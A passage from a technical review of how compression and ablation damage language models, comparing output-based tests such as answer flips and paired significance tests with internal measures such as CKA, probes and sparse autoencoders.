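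The counts aren't directly comparable, though. Each set of keys and values in these two Qwen models serves six or seven heads, so damage to one set can disable several heads at once. The decisive head for the names and the facts is also in the first layer of both models. Since other models also collapse without their first layer, ablating a head there may break the model in general instead of removing a circuit for names or facts. Venkatesh's control ablations targeted other layers, so they can't rule this out.

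The models also differed in starting ability. On Venkatesh's prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured the correct name by 1.37 logits and Pythia-6.9B by only 0.55, compared with 3.95 in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The two families differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require training matched models with and without them.

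## What has changed in a compressed model whose scores have not?

Self-repair keeps some damage from reaching the output, but other damage reaches the output without changing the benchmark score, often because the benchmark doesn't require the damaged ability. A better output test can find this second kind of damage without access to the model's internals. Research on layer pruning provides some of the clearest examples.

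### Multiple-choice scores after layer pruning

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they compared the residual stream $x$ that enters it with the stream $y$ that leaves it, using the angle between the two vectors:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

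They removed the block with the smallest average angle because it changed the stream's direction least. Then they briefly fine-tuned the model on web text so the remaining layers could adapt to the gap, a step they call healing.

On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, the Llama-2 models scored about the same until 45 to 55% of their layers were removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Beyond these limits, accuracy dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing.

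Scores on other tests of the same pruned models had no such flat region. After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with the share of layers removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Any amount of pruning also made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

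### What recovery training restores

People normally retrain a model after pruning it, so the more practical question is how much of the loss is permanent. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers generated by its unpruned version, which worked much better than fine-tuning on answers from public datasets.

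After this training, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original score on seven classification benchmarks, where the evaluator only compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers. On benchmarks that require the model to write out a solution, a program or a summary, it kept 63.4%.

These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests but almost none when the model has to generate a solution. If a model falls from 70% to 63% on four-option questions, it keeps 90% of its score but only 84% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. A model that could only guess would still keep 36% of its score.

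The gap remained when Shrestha and colleagues made recovery as easy as they could. They fine-tuned all the weights of the pruned models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on new problems of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2%, compared with its original 89.4%, and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with its original 46.1%.

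More training may not solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is Llama-3.1-8B with half of its layers removed and the rest trained on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the published model further, and it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. But its developers reported stronger results after additional training in mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the low score suggests that recovery takes a lot of training but doesn't show that it is impossible.

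### Arithmetic and parentheses

These failures might happen because pruned models ramble or repeat themselves and never get to an answer. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models and counted how often each model repeated four-token sequences. The removals that hurt Qwen and Llama most in mathematics and coding left their text largely fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral repeated itself a great deal but solved as many problems as before, because it rambled only after giving a valid answer.

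The pruned models had lost something more basic. When asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day, one model set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

To isolate this ability, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. The models had to produce only that digit, so a failure couldn't come from a long chain of reasoning. Removing just one layer near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially. With 25% of the layers removed, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and recovery training raised it to only 51.1%. Minitron's accuracy was 13%, barely better than picking one of the ten digits at random, while the original Llama-3.1-8B got 58% right.

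Coding has a similar basic requirement, closing every open parenthesis, and Qwen made many more errors of this kind without layer 23. But removing any single layer did little harm to summaries of news articles, except for the few layers the model needed to write coherent text at all. This is what one would expect if the damage consists of occasional small errors, because a summary can still be useful with a poorly chosen word, while one wrong digit spoils a calculation and one missing parenthesis stops a program from running.

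### How the scoring method changes the verdict on a layer

The result can depend on the scoring method even when the questions are the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. Only the first few layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the model had to generate its answer.

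Generation is more demanding because each token depends on the ones before it. If an altered model has an independent 1% chance of choosing a different token at each position, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no change is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Felicio found that such changes tend to cluster, which makes an unchanged answer more likely, and many changes are harmless. Even so, a rate of change that hardly matters for one-token answers can alter most long ones.

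Which layers matter most also depends on the task. Llama-3.1-8B relied on its first few layers to look up the value paired with a given key, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points on GSM8K without certain layers, including layers 6, 23 and 35. They interpret this to mean that the model depends on particular middle and deep layers for reasoning. But layer 35 is the model's last, and other models are also very sensitive to changes in their last layer, so its importance may have little to do with reasoning.

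These studies don't agree on every benchmark. Gromov and colleagues found that HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they pruned Llama-2-70B, while Song and colleagues could remove any single middle or late layer of Llama-3.1-8B with almost no effect on its HellaSwag scores. The reverse happened on MMLU with written-out reasoning, where the pruned Llama-2-70B held up well. The two groups used different models, and Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks chosen for their small effect on the stream. A claim that a layer is unnecessary is therefore incomplete without the model, the task and the scoring method.

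### Answers that flip in both directions

A stable score can also hide flips on the benchmark itself. Suppose that a model and its compressed copy answer the same 100 questions:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The original model and its compressed copy both score 60%, but 20 answers have flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues don't count cases where the copy replaces one wrong answer with another. Including these would have raised their flip counts on MMLU by 43%.

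Gains and losses can balance because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. This offsets the fact that a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. In Llama-2-70B, the probability of the top option exceeded that of the runner-up by 0.76 on average when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. In the example, the copy would gain ten right answers if 20 of the 40 wrong ones changed and half of those became right. Half is more than one in three, but the remaining options are rarely equally likely.

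The disturbance also seems to have no consistent direction. Felicio found that at positions where the two leading tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it.

As Dutta and colleagues dropped more of the last layers of Llama-2-13B, its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed at first, but the number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped. Flips were also more common on harder tests. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier benchmark.

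To see whether users would notice, Dutta and colleagues tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. For example, when a user asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included some from 1954. But a few compressed copies of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which they attribute to noise in the grading. The evidence linking flips to worse conversations therefore comes mostly from the larger models.

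### Separating damage from numerical noise

Some answers flip between runs even without compression. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests processed at the same time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that the same model can therefore give different answers on different runs, even when it always picks the most probable token. A compressed model's flip rate should be compared with the rate between two runs of the original model.

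They propose testing whether losses outnumber gains. Let $b$ be the number of newly wrong answers and $c$ the number of newly right ones. If the model hasn't become worse overall, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so

$$b \sim \text{Binomial}\left(b+c,\ \tfrac12\right).$$

If 15 of 20 flips are losses, for instance, the probability of at least that many by chance is 2.1%. On 100 questions, accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%. Someone who treated the two scores as independent samples would get a probability of about 8% and might dismiss the drop as noise. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive because it ignores the questions on which the two versions agree.

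With this test, Kübler and colleagues detected an accuracy drop of 0.79 percentage points in a Llama-3.1-8B model with quantized attention (p ≈ 0.00002). They could attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real degradation. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for calling differences of up to 2% negligible, because many such differences are real losses. Accuracy can therefore reveal more than its critics suggest if the benchmark is large and the analysis is paired.

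The test still detects only a net loss of correct answers, while the flip rate counts changes in both directions. If a compressed model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, the test shows no degradation, but the product has changed for a company that relied on the ten it lost.

Flips are also hard to interpret when the model was mostly guessing before compression. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande both before and after rounding to 6 bits, but answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly both times. Winogrande has two options per question, so 52% is close to chance. Two unrelated guessers with that score would both be right on about 27% of the questions, so these flips are weak evidence of lost ability.

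Rounding may not be the main cause of those flips. Rounding to 8 bits is usually almost harmless, yet Vicuna's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.31 to 9.24 in the 8-bit version. One of the 4-bit versions was only slightly worse, at 9.35. Running the original and its compressed copies under different conditions would produce this pattern.

KL divergence is a common alternative to counting flips, but it can make an improvement look larger than it is. If compression shifts the logits by a small amount $\epsilon$, the number of changed top tokens grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. In Felicio's tests of Gemma-3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding, the divergence was 29 to 57% of its level under ordinary rounding, but the share of changed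 tokens was 55 to 77% of its level under ordinary rounding.

### Uneven losses across inputs and languages

Averaging over different kinds of input can also hide damage. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. Three 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, but the losses were much larger on some tasks.

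The compressed models lost the most accuracy when they had to find information in a very long text, and the losses grew with the length of the input. One 4-bit method, the default in some popular software libraries, caused an average drop of 23 points at 128,000 tokens. It lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on a multilingual retrieval test by 59 points. Qwen2.5-72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points on the same test with the same method, so neither model size nor the number of bits could have predicted the difference.

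The 4-bit methods lowered English scores on that retrieval test by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Losses reached 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 points in languages with few online resources, such as Swahili and Tamil. Mekala and colleagues found no consistent difference between Latin and other scripts.

More severe rounding does produce such a difference in another recent test. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports how much rounding to 3 bits multiplied the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B:

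| Language | Perplexity after rounding, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| English | 1.35 times |
| Japanese | 3.04 times |
| Korean | 3.49 times |
| Arabic | 4.37 times |

The typical probability of the correct next token fell to 74% of its previous value in English and to 23% in Arabic. The drop was only slightly larger in French and Spanish than in English. The quantization procedure used English text for calibration, which may partly explain these differences. A correction trained separately for each language removed 70 to 83% of the perplexity increase for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Much of the damage in these languages therefore seems repairable, but an evaluation in English alone would have missed most of it.

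### Rare cases and stored knowledge

Dutta and colleagues cite studies by Hooker and colleagues in which compressed image classifiers became more biased although their accuracy held up. Compression doesn't always lower scores most for rare knowledge, however. When Mekala and colleagues asked language models to write short biographies, compression reduced factual accuracy most, by up to 3.7 points, for the people whom Wikipedia mentions most often. The smaller losses for obscure people don't show that knowledge of them is more robust, because the models knew so little about them before compression that their scores had little room to fall.

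A compressed model can score lower for factual accuracy without having lost the facts. Most of the decline in the biography test came from answers that contained no checkable claim, which counted as failures. With one 4-bit method, the share of such answers from Llama-3.1-70B rose from 29% to 52%. The compressed model may have retained many of the facts without stating them.

*OWL* (2025) tested how well models recall books they have memorised. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 25 points on newly translated passages, while a 4-bit version often matched the original. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was stable in both formats. The problem may therefore lie in that particular 8-bit copy rather than in 8-bit rounding generally, but someone who assumed that more bits meant less damage would have chosen the worse model.

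### Damage as a profile of symptoms

Two damaged models can have equally bad scores and fail in different ways. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In five models with about 1 billion parameters, they set between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix in one layer to zero. They then gave the damaged models prompts that tested skills such as comprehension and repeating a phrase. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the 112,426 outputs for symptoms adapted from a clinical test, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and false starts.

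Damage to attention matrices produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses, and damage to MLP matrices did so in 59.4%. These totals are close, but the mix of symptoms differed. After MLP damage, the models more often wrote vague, short or formulaic text and strayed from the prompt. Attention damage had a relatively greater effect on fluency and word forms.

These differences are reliable but small. The distance between the symptom profiles for attention and MLP damage was 3.7 percentage points, and it rose to 8.1 points when the whole matrix was zero. This distance is $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-m_i)^2}$, where $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the rates of symptom $i$ after attention and MLP damage.

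The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damaged layers. Missing word endings and function words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning came from damage to the first half of the network. False starts and hesitant text peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. Damage to the last 30% of the layers caused almost no symptoms.

The clinical names describe the text and don't imply that the models have aphasia. Roll and colleagues applied the same checks to 6,000 samples of human language, mostly from people with aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples but only 14.4% of the model outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the model outputs. Some of the models' loops come from always choosing the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. The labels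 also depend on the grader, as a second grading model confirmed the broad contrast between attention and MLP damage but disagreed about some individual symptoms.

Larger models needed more damage before symptoms appeared. At 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablations in a single layer. When they zeroed a quarter of one type of MLP matrix in several layers at once, 41% of outputs had repetition loops, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix.

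But a model can be damaged without showing symptoms on this test. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from models of similar size and found large losses in arithmetic even where the text remained fluent. The damage was greater because they removed whole layers instead of single matrices, but in either case a checklist of language symptoms would not detect a wrong sum in a well-formed sentence.

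## How can damage be measured inside the model?

An output test can't reveal the loss of an ability it doesn't exercise. A more direct way to look for damage is to run the original model and its altered copy on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers each layer passes on. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a thousand tokens produce about four million activations at a single layer, so a metric has to condense them, and every way of condensing them hides some kinds of damage.

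### Centered kernel alignment

A common choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ be a matrix of the original model's activations at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each entry of the activation vector. Let $Y$ hold the altered model's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

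$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

Features with large variance dominate this score. Suppose that a layer stores two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1, and that an alteration deletes the second one entirely. Then

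$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100} \approx 0.99995 .$$

Anything that depends on the second feature loses it completely, yet CKA barely drops. With many features of equal variance, deleting a share $s$ of them gives a CKA of $\sqrt{1-s}$, so a score of 0.95 can mean that a tenth of all features are gone.

Kornblith and colleagues regard the emphasis on large features as an advantage, because networks trained from different random starting points tend to have these features in common. They also wanted a score that ignores rotations, since two separately trained networks may store the same feature along different axes. The CKA between a set of activations and a rotated copy of it is therefore 1.

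CKA can miss damage in an altered copy of a model because it ignores rotations, while the copy's later layers still read fixed directions. If a later layer reads grammatical number from one direction and a rotation moves that information elsewhere, the layer now reads something else. The output could be nonsense even though CKA at the rotated layer is perfect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about similarity measures that ignore an even wider class of transformations, some of which change how a network behaves.

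Because CKA subtracts the column means, its value at a layer also stays the same when an alteration adds the same vector to that layer's activations for every input. Yet Gröger and colleagues raised average accuracy by more than 12 percentage points with this kind of addition.

CKA can also be high for unrelated activations. For two matrices of independent random numbers with $n$ rows and $p$ columns each, CKA is about $p/(n+p)$. With 100 inputs and 4,096 entries per vector, that is 0.98. An uncorrected score from a small sample therefore means little, but debiased versions of CKA correct for this bias.

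A single similarity score for a whole dataset can't show whether the model's representations changed slightly for all inputs or a lot for a few. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a measure that gives each input its own score.

### PCA similarity and PCA shift

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Xu and colleagues derive two measures from it. PCA similarity at a layer is the cosine between the first principal component of the original model, $c_1$, and that of the altered one. PCA shift is how far the average activation has moved along the original model's first two components:

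$$\Delta = \big((\bar h' - \bar h)\cdot c_1,\;\; (\bar h' - \bar h)\cdot c_2\big),$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar h'$ are the average activation vectors before and after the alteration. The mean PCA distance is the length of $\Delta$, averaged over all layers.

PCA shift can detect the constant additions that CKA ignores, but only in two of several thousand directions. It also misses any change that leaves the average activation unchanged. Because it uses the raw units of the activations, a distance of 10 may be large in one model and trivial in another, and layers with large activations dominate the average across layers.

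PCA similarity depends on a single direction. If the two largest variances are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap the first two components and reduce the similarity to 0 with little damage. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a similarity of −1 doesn't necessarily mean anything has reversed.

### Diagonal Fisher information

CKA and PCA don't take account of what the model does with its activations. Diagonal Fisher information does so by measuring how strongly the loss responds to each weight:

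$$F_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over some sample text. It serves as a cheap approximation to the diagonal of the Hessian, the curvature that Optimal Brain Damage uses to choose which weights to delete. If the values of $F$ are very different after an alteration, the model has come to rely on its weights in a different way.

A weight's Fisher information depends on the sample text. A weight that the model needs only for Korean can score near zero on English text. The weights of a backup component can also score low, because the component matters little until another one fails. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix also ignores interactions between weights, so it can't show that a model can lose either of two weights but not both. When a model gets worse at predicting the sample text, its gradients often grow, so a change in Fisher information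 may only repeat what perplexity already shows.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to find out whether they contain a particular piece of information. To test for grammatical number, the researcher runs the model on sentences labelled singular or plural and records the activation vector $h$ for each. The next step is to fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

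$$\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

predicts the label, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. High accuracy on new sentences means that a linear function can read the label from that layer.

After altering the model, the researcher can reuse the old probe to test whether the information is still where it was, or train a new one to test whether it is still there in any linearly readable form.

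The table applies these measures to the two-feature example, assuming the features are independent and symmetric around zero. The probe predicts whether the small feature is positive, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Change | CKA | PCA similarity | PCA shift | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the small feature | 0.99995 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Delete the large feature | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
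| Rotate the activations by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Add 5 to the small feature on every input | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 100% |

None of the five measures detects all four changes. Only the probes detect the loss of the small feature, and they do so because someone already knew to look for that feature.

Probes have other weaknesses. A probe may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. A newly trained probe may work perfectly on a feature that has shrunk to a hundredth of its size, even though later layers receive a much weaker signal. Some labels are easy to guess from the words in the sentence, so a probe's accuracy needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

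### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that researchers don't know in advance which features to test. A layer seems to store many more features than its activation vector has entries, so each entry takes part in several features and is hard to interpret alone. An SAE is a small separate network that translates the vector into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token:

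$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training adjusts the SAE until the reconstruction $\hat h$ is close to $h$ even though few features are active. Each $z_j$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is active. One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B turns an activation vector with 2,304 entries into 16,384 features.

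To test whether these features survive an alteration, a researcher can keep the original SAE and compare how active each feature is in the two models, or train a second SAE on the altered model and look for matching directions.

### Feature survival after rounding

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits and ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same Wikipedia text. Duan kept the original SAE fixed and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 in Gemma.

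Duan measured perplexity in two ways. One method split the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, so the model had no earlier context at the start of each block. The other moved a 2,048-token window through the text, 512 tokens at a time.

| Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity change, separate blocks | Perplexity change, moving window | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
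| 7 bits | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | not measured | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | not measured | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 18.7% of the active features had degraded. The improvement appeared in all five of Duan's text samples and also when perplexity was measured with a moving window. At 6 bits, nearly half of the features had degraded, yet one of the two ways of measuring perplexity still showed an improvement. Perplexity was a better warning of damage in Pythia-70M, where it rose by 14.7% at 6 bits and 62.4% of the features survived.

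The perplexity improvements are weak evidence about a model that works normally, because Gemma predicted badly even before any rounding. Its perplexity was 458.5 with separate blocks and 46.4 with the moving window, while *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model on text from the same collection. Sathyanarayanan and Xu started every window with a special token that marks the beginning of a text, and a missing token of this kind could explain much of the gap. The feature counts also come from short blocks, so they may not carry over either.

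The share of features that survive depends heavily on the threshold. When Pythia was rounded to 6 bits, 80.1% of features survived at a threshold of 0.8 and 44.4% at 0.95. The share also depends on the layer. With the same rounding, 99.95% survived at layer 2 and 62.4% at layer 4, possibly because rounding errors from earlier layers add up.

### What a degraded feature is

A simple model helps to interpret these correlations. Suppose that rounding adds independent noise to a feature, and let $\nu$ be the variance of the noise divided by the feature's own variance. The correlation is then

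$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu}} .$$

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to $\nu \approx 0.23$, and one of 0.5 to $\nu = 3$. If the noise is similar for all features, those with the weakest signals will fall below 0.9 first.

Duan found that when Gemma was rounded to 6 bits, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. A formula using only four statistics of the original model predicted very accurately which features would survive. Rounding at this level therefore mostly blurs weak features instead of removing a particular kind of content.

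Pruning affected nearly the same features as rounding. Duan deleted the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity about as much as rounding to 6 bits did, and 61.4% of the features fell below 0.9. The two sets of degraded features had a Jaccard overlap (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.79. That is about the maximum for sets of such different sizes, so pruning also degraded almost every feature that rounding had degraded. In Pythia the overlap was 0.86. When Duan ranked all active features by how much they had changed, the rankings for rounding and pruning had a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

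However, correlation doesn't detect every change. It is still 1 if an alteration halves a feature's activation on every token. Duan also didn't test whether the degraded features affected the model's answers, or whether anything that relied on them stopped working.

### Retraining the SAE on a pruned model

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) took the other approach, training separate SAEs on original and pruned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and a direction in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Wanda, a pruning method that considers the size of each weight's input as well as the weight itself, preserved more features than deleting the smallest weights. With 30% of the weights deleted from Gemma 2 2B, 79% of the features survived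 Wanda and 21% survived the simpler method.

Borobia and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the same unpruned model, each from a different random seed. Only about 2 to 4% of the features matched between them. They treat this as the noise floor and point out that the survival rates after mild pruning are many times higher. But they used one random seed as the reference for the comparisons between original and pruned models, so some of the matches may come from a shared starting point. It's also doubtful that an unmatched feature is gone, since most features go unmatched between seeds even when the model hasn't changed.

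Rare features survived better than common ones in all three model families. After the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B were deleted, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with only 14.6% of the most common fifth. Duan also found that features active more often were more vulnerable to rounding. A rarely active feature need not represent a rarely mentioned fact, so these results don't necessarily conflict with reports that compressed models lose rare facts first.

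Borobia and colleagues tested whether a feature's survival was related to its importance by removing single features from the model's activations and measuring the change in the model's predictions. They compared the 100 features that had the best matches in the pruned model's SAE to the 100 that had the worst. Removing a feature changed the next-token distribution by nearly the same amount in both groups, within 1.2%. They conclude that geometric survival doesn't predict causal importance.

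This result is weaker than it looks because removing a feature also introduced reconstruction error. The experiment replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, and in Gemma 3 1B the reconstruction already left 37% of the variance unexplained. Each token activates only 64 of the 9,216 features, so zeroing one feature usually adds little further change. The average KL divergence was 0.695 for the surviving features and 0.696 for the others, as we would expect if reconstruction error caused nearly all of the change in both cases. A comparison with the full reconstruction, with no feature removed, would have separated the two effects.

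Borobia and colleagues also tested the pruned models with public SAEs made for the unpruned ones. The SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 2.4% after Wanda had deleted half of the weights, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. The researchers recommend that people keep using such SAEs up to this level of pruning. However, a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model still works, because a few very large activations can dominate the share of variance explained, as they can with CKA.

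### Equal amounts of change, unequal damage

All these metrics treat damage as an amount of change. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether two changes of the same size do the same harm, using models that rounded their activations to a few bits as they ran. By the same second-order reasoning as for weights, an error of $\varepsilon_i$ in each entry of the activation vector should raise the loss roughly in proportion to

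$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2\,F_i ,$$

where $F_i$ is the Fisher information of that entry, calculated as for a weight. This omits interactions between entries and the first-order term, which averages to zero for independent noise but not necessarily for rounding errors. If these omissions are justified, only the size of the error in each entry matters.

One experiment compared the real rounding error with two substitutes. The first kept the size of each error but randomized its sign. The second was Gaussian noise with the same average power.

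| | Real rounding error | Same errors with random signs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy kept, one layer rounded to 3 bits (median of four model families) | 0.1% | 69.5% | 68.1% |
| Known answers lost, all layer inputs rounded to 4 bits after a rotation (Llama-3.2-3B) | 227 of 777 | 242 of 777 | 506 of 777 |

In the first test, the real rounding error destroyed the model's ability to copy from a repeated sequence, while substitutes of the same size left most of that ability intact. A few outliers had caused many small activations to round to zero, which deletes part of the signal in a coordinated way, whereas random errors partly cancel. SAE-like dictionaries also showed the difference, with rounding pushing features down and noise pushing them up.

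In the second test, a rotation before rounding spread the large values over many entries. The method undoes the rotation afterwards, so later layers still read the right directions. With the rotation, the rounding error behaved much more like noise, and random signs made almost no difference. Gaussian noise was now worse than the real error, because it had the same overall power but spread it differently over the entries. The model with Gaussian noise lost more than twice as many answers as the model with real rounding, even though their perplexities were close (8.94 and 8.84).

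These controls are useful for any internal metric. If a metric gives the same score to a rounding error and to its substitute with random signs, it can't distinguish a model that has kept most of its copying ability from one that has lost nearly all of it.

### Small shifts and large changes in behaviour

CKA can also miss changes in the behaviour of real models. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to stop answering harmful requests. Training LLaVA-1.5 on text alone also reduced the share of harmful image prompts it answered, from 86% to 1%. Yet debiased CKA between its internal representations of those images before and after training was still 0.95, which indicates little change.

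Balaji and colleagues suggest that the training moved a decision boundary near the output without changing the representations. That is possible, but a CKA of 0.95 doesn't establish it, because many small features could still have been lost. In the other five combinations of model and training method, a lower CKA went with a stronger effect on the untrained kind of input, so CKA was informative in most of their cases and badly misleading in one.

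A large internal change can also be misleading about where a failure originates. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied questions with typing errors and similar corruptions. They measured how far the activations moved at each layer, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activation vectors for the clean and corrupted versions of a question. They then reran the corrupted question with the clean activations restored at one layer and counted how often this recovered the right answer.

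In the two models where this restoration method worked reliably, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B, restoration tended to help least in the layers whose activations had shifted most (rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). This may be partly because restoring an early layer also corrects the input to every later layer, while the error often grows with depth. That explanation fits Llama-3 better than Phi-3.5, where the activations had shifted most near the input.

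The evidence is limited because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. The method also gave a positive correlation of 0.39 in Gemma-2-9B, although restoration worked poorly in that model. Labiosa and colleagues damaged the input, not the weights, so the result may not hold for compressed models.

They also found that the size of the shift can't be compared between models. With three further kinds of typing error, the final activations moved more than four times as far in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. But Llama still correctly answered 87 to 90% of the questions it had previously got right, while Phi correctly answered only 60 to 72%.

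### Is anything lost if the outputs stay the same?

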